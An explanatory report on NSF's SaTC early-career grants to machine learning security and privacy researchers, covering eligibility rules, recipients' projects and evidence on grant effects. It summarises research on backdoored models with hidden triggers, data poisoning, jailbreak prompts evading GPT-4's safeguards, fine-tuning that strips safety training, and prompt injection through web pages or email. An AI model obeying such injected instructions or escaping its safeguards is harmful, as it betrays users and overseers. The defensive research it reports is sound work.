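# NSF SaTC early-career awards to machine learning security researchers

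## How the awards work and which ones count

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that funds most academic research in computer science. NSF invites proposals by publishing a solicitation, which lists the topics, limits and rules. University researchers submit proposals, and NSF staff called program officers choose among them with advice from outside experts. Every grant has a principal investigator, the researcher who leads the work and is responsible for it. Most computing grants come from NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

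NSF funds security and privacy research largely through its SaTC program. The name stood for Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace until December 2024, when NSF issued a new solicitation and renamed the program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0. NSF's computing directorate, CISE, runs it with the directorates for mathematics and physical sciences, social sciences, and education. The Engineering Directorate took part in the previous round but not this one, according to *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation* (2024), a briefing note from the government relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates.

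Most SaTC money goes to ordinary research grants, for which new assistant professors compete against established groups. Two other grants have been reserved for new faculty. The CAREER award is a five-year grant for a plan that combines research and teaching. The CRII grant was a small starter grant that NSF has discontinued.

### Three names for the research

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. An image classifier learns from examples to label images, and an attacker can search for a small change to an image's pixels that produces the wrong label. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign might lead a self-driving car to treat the sign as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also add bad examples to the training data, which can make the trained model fail in general or only when the input contains a trigger the attacker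 chose.

Machine learning privacy is the study of what a trained model reveals about its training data and how to make it reveal less. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and lets outsiders query it. Without seeing the records, an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular patient's record was among them from how confident the model is about that patient. The best-known formal defense is differential privacy, in which the trainer adds enough random noise that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor.

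Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term funders use for AI that is robust, private, fair and open to inspection. It includes both of the other areas and a good deal of work that involves no attacker, such as finding out why a hiring model scores two similar applicants differently. SaTC is narrower. NSF's current solicitation, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, requires each research proposal to describe a specific risk, malicious intent or threat scenario, and it directs reliability work to other programs if it involves no malicious threat. Adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning are both among the solicitation's listed examples, but a fairness project with no adversary would probably need funding from elsewhere.

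### The rules side by side

The table compares the SaTC 2.0 rules for research grants with the rules in two other NSF solicitations. *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* (2022) is still in force, and *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) Research Initiation Initiative (CRII)* (2023) was the last solicitation for CRII. The entry on CAREER panels comes from NSF's slides for the 2025 competition.

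| | CAREER award | CRII grant (2023 rules) | SaTC research grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lead | Untenured assistant professors with at least a 50% tenure-track post, or the equivalent | Untenured researchers in the first three years of a post and within six years of the PhD, outside the top research universities, with no earlier federal grant as leader | Tenured and tenure-track faculty, and full-time research or teaching staff |
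| Size | At least $400,000 in computing | Up to $175,000 | Up to $1.2 million |
| Length | Five years | Two years | Up to four years |
| Attempts | One a year, three in all | One a year, two in all | Two research proposals in any 12 months, no lifetime limit |
| Co-leaders | None | None | Allowed |
| Teaching plan | Compulsory | None | Optional, up to $50,000 of the budget |
| Review | In CISE, mostly panels that handle only CAREER proposals | Reviewers ask whether the work would yield a basis for later proposals | Panels, with proposals welcome all year |
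| Route to SaTC | Applicant selects SaTC as the program; NSF has the final say | Applicant puts "SaTC" in the title | Applicant answers the SaTC solicitation |

A CAREER award totals much more than a CRII grant because it lasts longer. The yearly amounts are close, with a CAREER minimum of $80,000 and a CRII maximum of $87,500. For a CAREER award in computing, NSF expects the budget to cover one month of the professor's salary, one graduate student and two trips each year. CAREER awards have no upper limit, but many programs keep them near the minimum so they can make more awards. A SaTC research grant at the cap would provide $300,000 a year, often shared by several investigators.

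The programs also differ in breadth. NSF expects to make about 75 SaTC 2.0 awards a year, 60 for research and 15 for education, from $60 million, an average of $800,000 each. CAREER makes about 500 awards a year, worth $250 million, across every science NSF supports, and only a small part of this funding goes to computer security. CRII had $10 million a year for 55 to 60 grants across all of CISE, including SaTC.

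A CAREER award is unusually focused on one person. NSF returns without review any proposal that names a co-leader, and it expects the money to support mainly the applicant's own research. The applicant has to show how the research and teaching will support each other, for example through a new course based on the research or work with schools. The department head has to send a letter committing the department to mentoring the applicant. According to NSF's *FAQ* (2022) for applicants, there are no restrictions based on citizenship or years since the doctorate, and a recipient who moves to another eligible institution may take the award along. Researchers who have already had federal grants can still receive a CAREER award, so a researcher could win a CRII grant first and a CAREER award later, but not the reverse, because CRII excluded anyone who had already led a federal grant.

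Separate CAREER panels affect who wins. In CISE, assistant professors have mostly competed with one another, whereas in some other parts of NSF a CAREER proposal can compete with ordinary research proposals. This describes past awards better than future ones, because NSF restructured itself in December 2025 and announced in a January 2026 letter to computing researchers that program officers now have more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs. *Preparing to apply for NSF CAREER in 2026*, a UC Davis guide, lists the changes for applicants as fewer required reviewers, reviews by NSF's own staff, and panels only at the program's discretion.

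### How CRII narrowed and closed

Farnam Jahanian, then head of CISE, announced CRII on May 28, 2014, in *New Funding Opportunity to Support Early-Career CISE Researchers*. CRII was for new computing faculty generally. Applicants had to be in the first two years of an academic post, not counting postdoctoral work, and could not have led a federal grant before. The money was meant to pay for a professor's first graduate students and for preliminary results that would strengthen a later CAREER proposal, although CAREER applicants did not need a CRII grant.

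By 2021 the window had grown to three years. NSF still took proposals from any accredited US college or university, but it excluded applicants who already had enough money from all sources for more than 24 months of full-time graduate student support. Money already spent counted toward the limit, and faculty at mainly undergraduate colleges were exempt. New professors at wealthy departments often arrive with start-up funds well above that limit, so the rule must have excluded many of them.

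In 2022 NSF shifted the eligibility test from the applicant to the institution, restricting that year's competition to non-profit research organizations and to colleges and universities outside R1, the "very high research activity" class in the Carnegie Classification of US higher education. The restriction first applied to the September 19, 2022 deadline, so it affects grants from about 2023 onward. NSF dropped the 24-month limit from the eligibility rules at the same time. New security professors at R1 universities could no longer apply, even if they had little money, while those with generous start-up funds at universities just below R1 now could. The 2023 solicitation used the latest Carnegie classification at each deadline, so a university's promotion to R1 would make its new faculty ineligible too.

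SaTC grants made through CRII in 2019 and 2024 therefore drew on different pools of applicants. The later grants include no R1 professors because of the rule, so their absence is not evidence that NSF or the professors had lost interest in machine learning security.

NSF now marks CRII as archived but gives no date and names no successor. In mid-August 2025, HigherGov, a commercial database of government funding, still listed the program as open, with a deadline of September 17 and a scheduled archive date of October 17, 2025. NSF therefore archived it later, most likely that autumn. Since the 2022 change, almost the only people eligible had been new faculty at smaller universities, so the closing mainly hurt them. They can still apply for a CAREER award or an ordinary SaTC grant, but they no longer have a starter grant to help them produce the preliminary data that help such proposals win.

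### Which awards count

NSF's public record of each award lists the programs NSF has assigned it to. An award counts as a SaTC early-career award if it is a CAREER or CRII award and SaTC is among its listed programs, regardless of its title or subject.

A search of award titles for "SaTC" will find the small CRII grants but can miss the large CAREER grants. CRII applicants in this field had to begin their titles with "CRII: SaTC:", while a CAREER title begins with "CAREER:" and doesn't have to name a program.

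An award's subject can also be misleading. In July 2025 Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University began a CAREER project called *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*, worth $599,991 through June 2030. The project is plainly about adversarial machine learning. Its abstract opens with the vulnerability of learning systems to security attacks and uses the stop sign with the sticker as its example. But NSF lists the award under CAREER and under Information Integration and Informatics, a CISE program separate from SaTC. In the 2023 CRII solicitation, the two programs were in different divisions. Liu's award therefore doesn't count as a SaTC award.

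An award about attacks can end up outside the security program through either the applicant's choice or NSF's. A CAREER applicant must select at least one NSF program and may select several, with the most relevant one first. NSF can then move the proposal if another program suits it better, and NSF's decision is final. Liu may have chosen the informatics program, or NSF may have moved the proposal there; the public record shows only where it ended up. Two professors with nearly the same project can therefore end up in different programs, so the difference is little evidence about the science.

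Counting by listing is still the right way to measure what SaTC did, because counting by subject would credit SaTC with awards that other programs made. The listing does leave out people like Liu, so a list of SaTC early-career awards will always be shorter than a list of the early-career researchers whom NSF supports in machine learning security.

In the opposite case, a CAREER award might list SaTC as its program but have a title about the security of online services and an abstract that hardly mentions learning. It is clearly a SaTC early-career award, but whether it also supported machine learning security depends on what the recipient did with the money. The best evidence is in the resulting papers, because researchers normally acknowledge their grants by award number. If several papers on poisoned training data list this award's number, the award should be counted. A single acknowledgment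 is weaker evidence, because papers often list four or five grants and the reader cannot tell which of them paid for the student who did the work.

### Where each instrument stands in December 2026

CAREER is open to new proposals, and the next deadline is July 28, 2027, still under the 2022 solicitation, according to NSF's Grants.gov listing updated on November 20, 2026. The latest competition closed on July 22, 2026. Most applicants hear within six months, so most decisions should arrive by late January 2027.

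CRII is closed, and a new assistant professor who wants SaTC money now has to choose between CAREER and the ordinary grants.

SaTC 2.0 is open for research proposals, but NSF stopped accepting education proposals to the program in July 2025 and referred proposers to other programs. SaTC was not part of the $1.5 billion in funding opportunities that NSF released on August 17, 2026, several of which, according to the University of Kentucky, updated core programs to match the agency's reorganization. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) has twelve entries, and the only one from CISE is Expeditions in Computing, which supports ambitious research across all of computing. The Grants.gov listing for SaTC 2.0, first posted in December 2024 and updated on October 5, 2026, still shows the original solicitation number, $60 million in funding and $1.2 million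 award cap. The next target date for proposals is January 25, 2027.

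## Recipients, their projects and their later work

Nine researchers in machine learning security and privacy received the CAREER awards described here between 2016 and 2026. One, Ting Wang, had previously held a CRII grant. The evidence that SaTC made the award is strong for some of the nine and weak for others, because university announcements often credit NSF without naming a program. A table after the project descriptions lists the evidence for each.

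### Training against the worst case

Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, began a five-year, $500,000 CAREER award on June 3, 2021. Li had already carried out the stop sign attack with printed stickers and shown that a specially designed 3D object could fool a self-driving car's laser sensors.

The basic defense against such attacks is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that its average error on the training examples is small. Adversarial training tries to keep that average small even after an attacker has changed every example in the most damaging way allowed. Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT gave the method its standard form in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

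> choose θ to minimize the average, over examples (x, y), of: max over |Δ| ≤ r of L(θ, x + Δ, y)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. Δ is the attacker's change to x, and r is the most the attacker may change any one feature (in an image, any one pixel). L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse.

In a simple example, a model multiplies two features by 2 and −1, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above zero. It correctly answers yes to the input (0.5, 0.4), with a total of 0.6. If an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.25, the worst attack lowers the first and raises the second. This cuts the total by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, to −0.15, which changes the answer to no. A second model with weights 1 and 0 gives the original input a total of 0.5, but the attacker can lower it by at most 0.25, so the answer is still yes.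 Under the standard logistic loss, the first model has a lower loss than the second on the original input (0.44 against 0.47) and a higher loss on the attacked one (0.77 against 0.58). Ordinary training would therefore favor the first model on this example, and adversarial training would favor the second.

A neural network has no such shortcut for finding the worst change. The trainer has to approximate it with a series of small steps that each raise the loss, so training takes several times as much computation. Even with this training, the best network from Madry and colleagues correctly labeled only 46% of attacked images from a standard set of small photographs, compared with 87% of ordinary ones.

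Even the 46% is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, since a better search might find changes that this one missed. Certification avoids this problem by proving a limit on what any change can do. The proof is short for the second model above. The total is 0.5 and only the first feature counts, with weight 1, so no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer. For large networks, the same kind of proof is slow, and its limits are often too loose to be useful.

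Li aimed to improve certification and give models outside knowledge. In *NSF CAREER Award Positions Bo Li to Provide a More Secure Framework*, Seidlitz (2021) reports Li's reasoning that people resist these attacks better than models do, so giving models the kind of extra information people use should help. For example, a system might include the rule that stop signs have eight sides. If its sign reader outputs "speed limit" but a separate shape detector finds an octagon, the system can flag the conflict, so an attacker has to fool both parts at once. Li also planned to extract useful information automatically from models and their data, and to demonstrate the guarantees in applications such as self-driving cars. Li expected the money to pay for two more doctoral students and some computing equipment.

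Li's later honors, according to the University of Illinois, include first prize in a 2022 international competition for verifying neural networks. Li's best-known later study is probably *DecodingTrust*, which Boxin Wang and colleagues published in 2023 with Li as senior author. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and robustness to altered text. GPT-4 usually did better on standard benchmarks but was more vulnerable to prompts written to get around its safeguards. The researchers suggested this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, profiles Li under its program on the science of trustworthy AI.

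### Flaws inside the model

Many developers build on models that others have trained, and an attacker can tamper with those models. Ting Wang's CAREER project, which began at Lehigh University in 2019 and moved with Wang to Penn State, was about this risk. The abstract of the Penn State award, *Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*, describes models with backdoors, which fail only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Testing such a model on ordinary examples won't reveal the backdoor.

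Wang planned to find patterns that backdoored models have in common and to build tools that detect a backdoor, locate its trigger and repair the model. One common way to look for a trigger is to find, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model put every input in that class. If nine classes need a large pattern and the tenth needs only a few pixels, the tenth is suspicious. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*, a poster for SaTC's meeting of principal investigators, Wang (2022) says the main difficulty is that the models' size and complexity make malicious behavior hard to reason about.

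The abstract also described a planned test bed for attacks and defenses. In *TrojanZoo* (2022), Ren Pang and colleagues, including Wang, presented an open-source test bed that runs many backdoor attacks against many defenses under the same conditions. They found that attackers who adapted to a particular defense could often evade it, and that defenses did better when they also used information about how the model reached its answers.

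Weijie Zhao of the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) won a five-year CAREER award in 2026 for a related project. According to RIT's *Professor earns NSF CAREER Award to defend AI models from attackers*, Zhao wants to trace a harmful output back to the inputs or training data that caused it and then remove the behavior without retraining the whole model. For example, if a defender traced a chatbot's dangerous medical advice to 50 documents out of several million, the defender could cancel the effect of those 50 and use a simpler stand-in model to check that nothing else had changed. Tracing is the hard part because every document slightly affects every weight. The award is too recent to have produced results.

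Yizheng Chen of the University of Maryland has a CAREER award to study language models that write insecure code even when nobody has tampered with them. The university's *Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Security of AI Coding Tools* describes a plan to teach the models to write secure code without making them worse at programming in general.

### Privacy of training data

Most of the privacy projects build on differential privacy, which is an inequality:

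> Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the training procedure with its random noise, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε limits how far one record can shift the probabilities. The number δ is a small allowance, perhaps one in a million, for results that break the limit.

Suppose δ is zero and ε is 0.1, so that exp(ε) is about 1.105. If a hospital's training procedure would give some result 20% of the time without a certain patient's record, it can give that result at most 22.1% of the time with it. An outsider who initially sees a 50% chance that the patient is in the data can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% by studying the model. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20, and the same outsider could reach 95%. A claim that a model is differentially private therefore means little without the value of ε.

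To train a model privately, programmers usually cap how much any one record can change the weights at each step and then add random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate. Raef Bassily of Ohio State University won a $500,060 CAREER award in 2022 to study how much accuracy a model must lose to protect privacy. In the university's *Bassily’s NSF CAREER award will enhance data privacy* (2022), Bassily calls the performance of existing methods "far from satisfactory" and attributes this to a lack of theory. According to the university, the project would find the limits first and then design algorithms that come close to them.

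Bassily and three colleagues had already found the limit for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Their 2019 paper, *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, showed that, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, the unavoidable error has two parts: 1/√n from having only n records, and √d/(εn) from keeping them private, where d is the number of weights. With 100,000 records, ε at 1 and 100 weights, the first part is about 0.003 and the second 0.0001, so privacy adds very little error. With 100 million weights, the second part rises to 0.1, far more than the first. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest why privacy gets harder as models grow.

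Shagufta Mehnaz of Penn State works on measuring how much private information machine learning models leak. Mehnaz's CAREER award, *Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models*, began in July 2025 and is worth an estimated $632,430. It concerns models trained on tables, such as patient records or loan applications, and focuses on model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to infer facts about the people in its training data. Researchers have studied model inversion closely for images but much less for tables.

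Mehnaz's project also examines which people are most at risk. An attacker might guess patients' diagnoses correctly 55% of the time on average, which may be little better than chance, but 90% of the time for a small ethnic group with few records in the data. An audit that reported only the average would miss that group's higher risk. According to the National Science Foundation, the planned defenses concentrate protection on high-risk records instead of adding the same noise everywhere. The project also covers federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their records, and one of them may be the attacker. Penn State's interview about the award, *Preventing privacy breaches and strengthening trust*, lists open-source tools, competitions and workshops among the plans.

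Tianhao Wang of the University of Virginia wants to release artificial data in place of real records. UVA Research News' *Four UVA Engineering Faculty Earn NSF Career Awards* (2026) reports a five-year award of $677,866. A common method is to count, for example, how many patients of each age have each diagnosis, add noise to the counts, and generate artificial patient records that match the noisy counts. Analysts can then study these records as often as they like without further loss of privacy, because the noise was added before anyone saw the data. However, the artificial data will be reliable only for patterns that the chosen counts capture.

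Before the award, Wang had worked on data about networks of people. The standard training method hardly applies to such data because the model passes information between neighbors, so one person's record affects the results for many others. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023) dealt with this in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* by training on specially sampled small pieces of the network.

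### From fake accounts to language models

Prateek Mittal of Princeton and Neil Gong, now at Duke, each won a CAREER award for research that covered fake accounts on social networks, and later worked on the safety of language models.

Mittal's project ran from February 2016 to January 2021. *Trustworthy Social Systems Using Network Science*, its page on CPS-VO, a website for NSF-funded security researchers, describes one part on privacy and one on fake accounts. The privacy part addressed a gap in differential privacy, which hides one record at a time even though friends' records often reveal the same facts. If three records all show where a group of friends had dinner, and each record has a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the dinner gets only the weaker guarantee of ε = 0.3. Mittal proposed a version that accounts for such links. The other part treated detecting fake accounts as an adversarial machine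 learning problem, assuming that the people who create them will change their methods once they learn how the detector works.

During the award period, *DEEProtect* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2017) applied a similar idea to phones, with a system that limits what an app can infer about its user from sensor data. Mittal later worked on language models. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi, Mittal and colleagues, showed that further training on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. Mittal received the ACM Grace Hopper Award for separate work on internet privacy and security, according to Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal wins ACM Grace Hopper Award* (2024).

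Gong's CAREER award began at Iowa State University in March 2018. The National Science Foundation's *Graph-Based Security Analytics* describes methods that find malicious accounts, computers or websites by using the links between them. A typical method starts with a few known fake accounts and spreads suspicion to the accounts connected to them. The operator of the fake accounts can respond by befriending real users, so Gong also planned to study how well the methods work against an opponent who knows about them. Gong took the project to Duke, where it ran from March 2019 to February 2026, according to Duke University's *Graph-Based Security Analytics*.

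Gong's work soon moved to machine learning in general. Duke University's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021) reports a three-year, $360,000 Army grant for defenses provably secure against altered inputs and poisoned training data. Gong then turned to prompt injection, in which a language model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email it reads. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), Yupei Liu, Gong and colleagues tested five attacks and ten defenses on ten models and seven tasks, and found none of the defenses good enough. Duke University's *Neil Gong* lists an ordinary SaTC grant on the same problem for 2025 to 2029. According to Penn State's *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the partners in that grant attribute the problem to applications that don't separate data from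 instructions.

### CRII grants

Ting Wang's first grant, a CRII award of $168,683, began at Lehigh in July 2016. A CAREER award followed three years later, the sequence NSF intended for CRII recipients. The CRII project was about phone apps that use deep learning to personalize their services. According to NSF, Wang proposed to run the learning in an isolated part of the phone and to check, before and while an app ran, that it obeyed the user's privacy rules.

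Other good examples are hard to find. Illinois Tech (2023) announced a two-year CRII grant to Ren Wang for neural networks that borrow ideas from the immune system to resist attacks, but the announcement doesn't link the grant to SaTC. A CPS-VO list of projects, apparently from SaTC's 2022 meeting, has five titles that begin "CRII: SaTC:". Their topics include malware, cyber risk and social network honeypots, but none is about protecting a learning system. The list covers only one meeting and often shortens titles, so it is not enough to establish that such grants were rare.

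### The evidence for SaTC funding

| Recipient | Award | Dates | Evidence that SaTC made the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagufta Mehnaz | CAREER: Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models Trained on Tabular Data | 2025–2030 | NSF's program listing |
| Ting Wang | CRII: SaTC: Re-Envisioning Contextual Services and Mobile Privacy in the Era of Deep Learning | From 2016 | The title, as given by CPS-VO |
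| Raef Bassily | CAREER: Extending the Foundations of Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning | From 2022 | Ohio State names SaTC as the funder |
| Ting Wang | CAREER: Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models | 2019–2023 | Wang presented it at SaTC's 2022 meeting |
| Yizheng Chen | CAREER: Secure Code Generation with Large Language Models | Probably from 2025 | Maryland names the NSF division that houses SaTC |
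| Prateek Mittal | CAREER: Trustworthy Social Systems Using Network Science | 2016–2021 | Project page on CPS-VO |
| Neil Gong | CAREER: Graph-Based Security Analytics | 2018–2026 | Project page on CPS-VO |
| Bo Li | CAREER award on machine learning robustness | From 2021 | Subject only |
| Tianhao Wang | CAREER award on private synthetic data | 2026 | Subject only |
| Weijie Zhao | CAREER: Defending Machine Learning Models from Adversarial Threats via Unified Interpretability and Attribution | 2026 | Subject only |

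The first four awards can be treated as SaTC awards with some confidence. The next three probably are too, although CPS-VO also lists projects from other programs. It is unclear whether the awards to Li, Tianhao Wang and Zhao came from SaTC, since Xiaorui Liu's CAREER award on robust learning went through a different program. The CPS-VO list includes two more CAREER projects that look like SaTC awards, Jaewoo Lee's on differentially private learning and Yingjie Lao's on hardware attacks against deep learning.

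### Researchers funded in other ways

Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison received a CAREER award in 2023 through Robust Intelligence, another NSF program. According to the university's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023), the project seeks learning methods that stay safe in open-world environments, where a model encounters things it has never seen. A self-driving car's model may be confidently wrong about a kangaroo it has never seen, much as it may be about a doctored stop sign. But the kangaroo case involves no attacker, so a project about it would belong elsewhere under SaTC's current rules.

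SaTC also funded important work on robustness through ordinary grants, which a count of early-career awards leaves out. MIT held one from August 2018 to July 2021. CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* says that the team would study the power and limits of adversarial training, ask how hard robustness is to achieve in principle, and design models whose robustness a computer can verify. Madry and colleagues had published their version of adversarial training a year before the grant began. Kamalika Chaudhuri, a machine learning researcher at UC San Diego, led the university's part of a $10 million SaTC center, according to the university's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

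## How much of the recipients' influence the awards explain

A claim that SaTC's early-career awards shaped machine learning security could mean that the recipients became influential, that the awards helped them do so, or that the awards made them a cohort, a group whose members work with and influence one another. Citations, prizes and later grants are enough to show influence. Showing that an award helped requires some idea of how the recipient would have done without it. Showing that the recipients are a cohort requires evidence that they work together because of the awards.

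The later work of older recipients such as Mittal, Gong and Li leaves little doubt that they have been influential, but it doesn't show what caused their influence. In physics, Olivant's *Evaluating scientific impact* compares papers by 262 people who won CAREER awards between 1995 and 2015 with papers by 250 randomly chosen associate professors. Such a comparison can show whether CAREER winners attract more citations, but not whether the award was the reason, because NSF didn't pick the winners at random.

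### Why winners would do better anyway

Reviewers try to pick applicants who will succeed. If they are any good at it, the winners will later outperform the rejected applicants even if the grant has no effect.

Suppose 400 new professors apply and 80 get grants. With or without a grant, each of the 100 strong applicants has a 40% chance of writing an influential paper in the next ten years, and each of the other 300 has a 10% chance. Reviewers can only partly tell who is strong, so they fund half of the strong applicants and a tenth of the rest.

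| | Applicants | Expected to write an influential paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, funded | 50 | 20 |
| Other, funded | 30 | 3 |
| Strong, rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Other, rejected | 270 | 27 |

Of the 80 winners, 23 (29%) write an influential paper, compared with 47 of the 320 losers (15%). Winners are about twice as likely to do so, even though the grant had no effect.

Gong's record is an example of this selection. Iowa State University reports that Gong and a graduate student, Xiaoyu Cao, published a defense for neural networks at a 2017 security conference that accepted 44 of 231 submissions. Gong's CAREER award began in March 2018, so it can't be the reason Gong took up adversarial machine learning.

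Researchers usually address this problem by comparing applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. In the example, suppose the last 20 people funded and the first 20 rejected each include 10 strong applicants. Each group would produce about five influential papers, and the false effect would disappear. If real data still showed a clear gap at the cutoff, the grant would be the likely cause. The method reveals little about how grants affect applicants far from the cutoff, including the best ones.

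### Narrow wins and narrow losses

The Dutch research council gives recent PhDs early-career grants of €250,000, strictly in order of evaluation score. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success, regardless of ability.

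Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. The grant seems to have improved the winners' careers without measurably improving their research.

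Part of the funding gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant (40% did, compared with 59% of winners). If the winners who applied had succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15% of all winners would have received one, so the extra applications explain a little under a third of the gap. The rest came from the higher success rate of winners who applied, perhaps because the earlier grant impressed reviewers or because winners had more time to write a good proposal.

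Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, made a similar comparison at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They followed 561 narrow winners and 623 narrow losers, who had all first applied to NIH within the previous three years. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A narrow loss led to an estimated 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. The losers who stayed published about as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

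Wang and colleagues suggest that the setback itself made the losers better. Another possible explanation is that the weaker losers had left. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the losers still did better. I don't think this test settles which explanation is right.

That test may not remove enough weak winners. Suppose 30% of winners leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, while the weakest 40% of losers leave. Removing another tenth of the winners would still leave many weak researchers among them. The finding that losing drives people out is more reliable, because it is based on everyone who applied.

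The newest study supports the same conclusion as the Dutch one. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the final stage of the UK Medical Research Council's early-career competitions between 2006 and 2016. About half of them won. The researchers weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched on age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded traits, instead of using a cutoff. Winners later had about 0.6 standard deviations more research income a year, but overall their publications and citations didn't differ significantly from the losers'. Women who won did gain about a quarter of a standard deviation more citations than women who lost. Weighting can't correct for anything the council didn't record, such as how promising an applicant's ideas were.

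None of these studies is about computer security. The effect on later funding probably applies best, since a CAREER award is prominent on any later application. But it may be smaller in the US, because one program was the main source of money for young Dutch scientists, while an American who is turned down can apply to the military or a company, or try CAREER again. The Dutch effect on professorships applies less well, because CAREER applicants already have tenure-track posts or the equivalent. The NIH figures come from a field where losing a grant can shut a laboratory, and security research usually needs less equipment.

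Walls studied NSF grants in a thesis on academic economists. A first grant increased an economist's citations and number of different co-authors, but not their number of publications. Walls concluded that the grant worked more through contacts or as a signal of quality than by making economists more productive.

Repeating the Dutch study for SaTC would require the reviews of rejected applicants, which NSF keeps confidential. It would also be harder, because NSF program officers use their judgment and don't simply fund proposals in order of score.

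### What CAREER did for its first recipients

NSF commissioned an evaluation of CAREER itself, but it is now very old. Millsap, Hill and colleagues, in *Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) Program External Evaluation Summary Report*, surveyed the 1,037 people who won awards from 1995 to 1997, and 77% replied. They mainly compared the winners with new faculty who had ordinary NSF grants and had never applied for CAREER, so the evaluation tests CAREER against other NSF funding, not against having no grant.

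The two groups differed most in how many had students writing theses based on the funded work, at 88% of CAREER recipients and 49% of the other group. Tenure rates were nearly the same, at 34% and 31%, although about 60% of respondents had not yet come up for promotion or tenure.

The groups were not well matched. Computing researchers made up 26% of the CAREER recipients but only 4% of the comparison group. Millsap and colleagues adjusted for field, age, gender, minority status and type of university, but they warn that the recipients may have been more motivated, confident or competent to begin with.

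The most direct way an award might matter is by paying doctoral students. A computing award today covers about one student for five years, roughly the length of a US doctorate, so it pays for about one new PhD. In the survey, 93% of recipients spent money on graduate students, and about two-thirds wanted larger awards, typically so they could support more than one student.

The evidence that an award helps with tenure is weaker. Among recipients who had tenure, 56% called the award a major factor (52% at the top research universities and 64% elsewhere). Department heads also rated it important. But if tenure rates hardly differed, an ordinary NSF grant may have impressed tenure committees just as much.

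The evidence that an award leads to more funding later comes mainly from the Dutch and British studies. In the Dutch study, winners received later grants more often than losers did, but their grants were no larger. Gong's later funding fits this pattern, with an Army award three years after the CAREER award and an ordinary SaTC grant in 2025. But one career isn't enough to separate the effect of the award from the effect of the ability that won it.

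### One recipient's students

Gong's students are a good place to look for the effect of paying for doctorates. *Neil Zhenqiang Gong*, a web page from his Iowa State years, lists four doctoral students, including Binghui Wang, Xiaoyu Cao and Jinyuan Jia. Wang is now an assistant professor at Illinois Tech and has also won a CAREER award in the same field, for work to make machine learning models more trustworthy, according to Moffitt's *Tackling Machine Learning Vulnerabilities with NSF CAREER Award*.

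It is much harder to show that the first award paid for this. On an Iowa State University page, Gong credits two NSF awards, CNS-1750198 and CNS-1801584, and a forensic science center funded by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but doesn't say which grant supported which student. Cao was working with Gong before the CAREER award began. The award was probably one of several that funded the group, and without it Gong might have had fewer students or might have paid the same ones from another source.

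### Other explanations

Military funding is a serious rival explanation for Gong's influence. The Army award paid more per year than the minimum CAREER award in computing, and its subject was closer to Gong's later research. But the CAREER award came first and may have helped Gong win the Army award, in which case some of the Army award's effect is indirectly due to CAREER.

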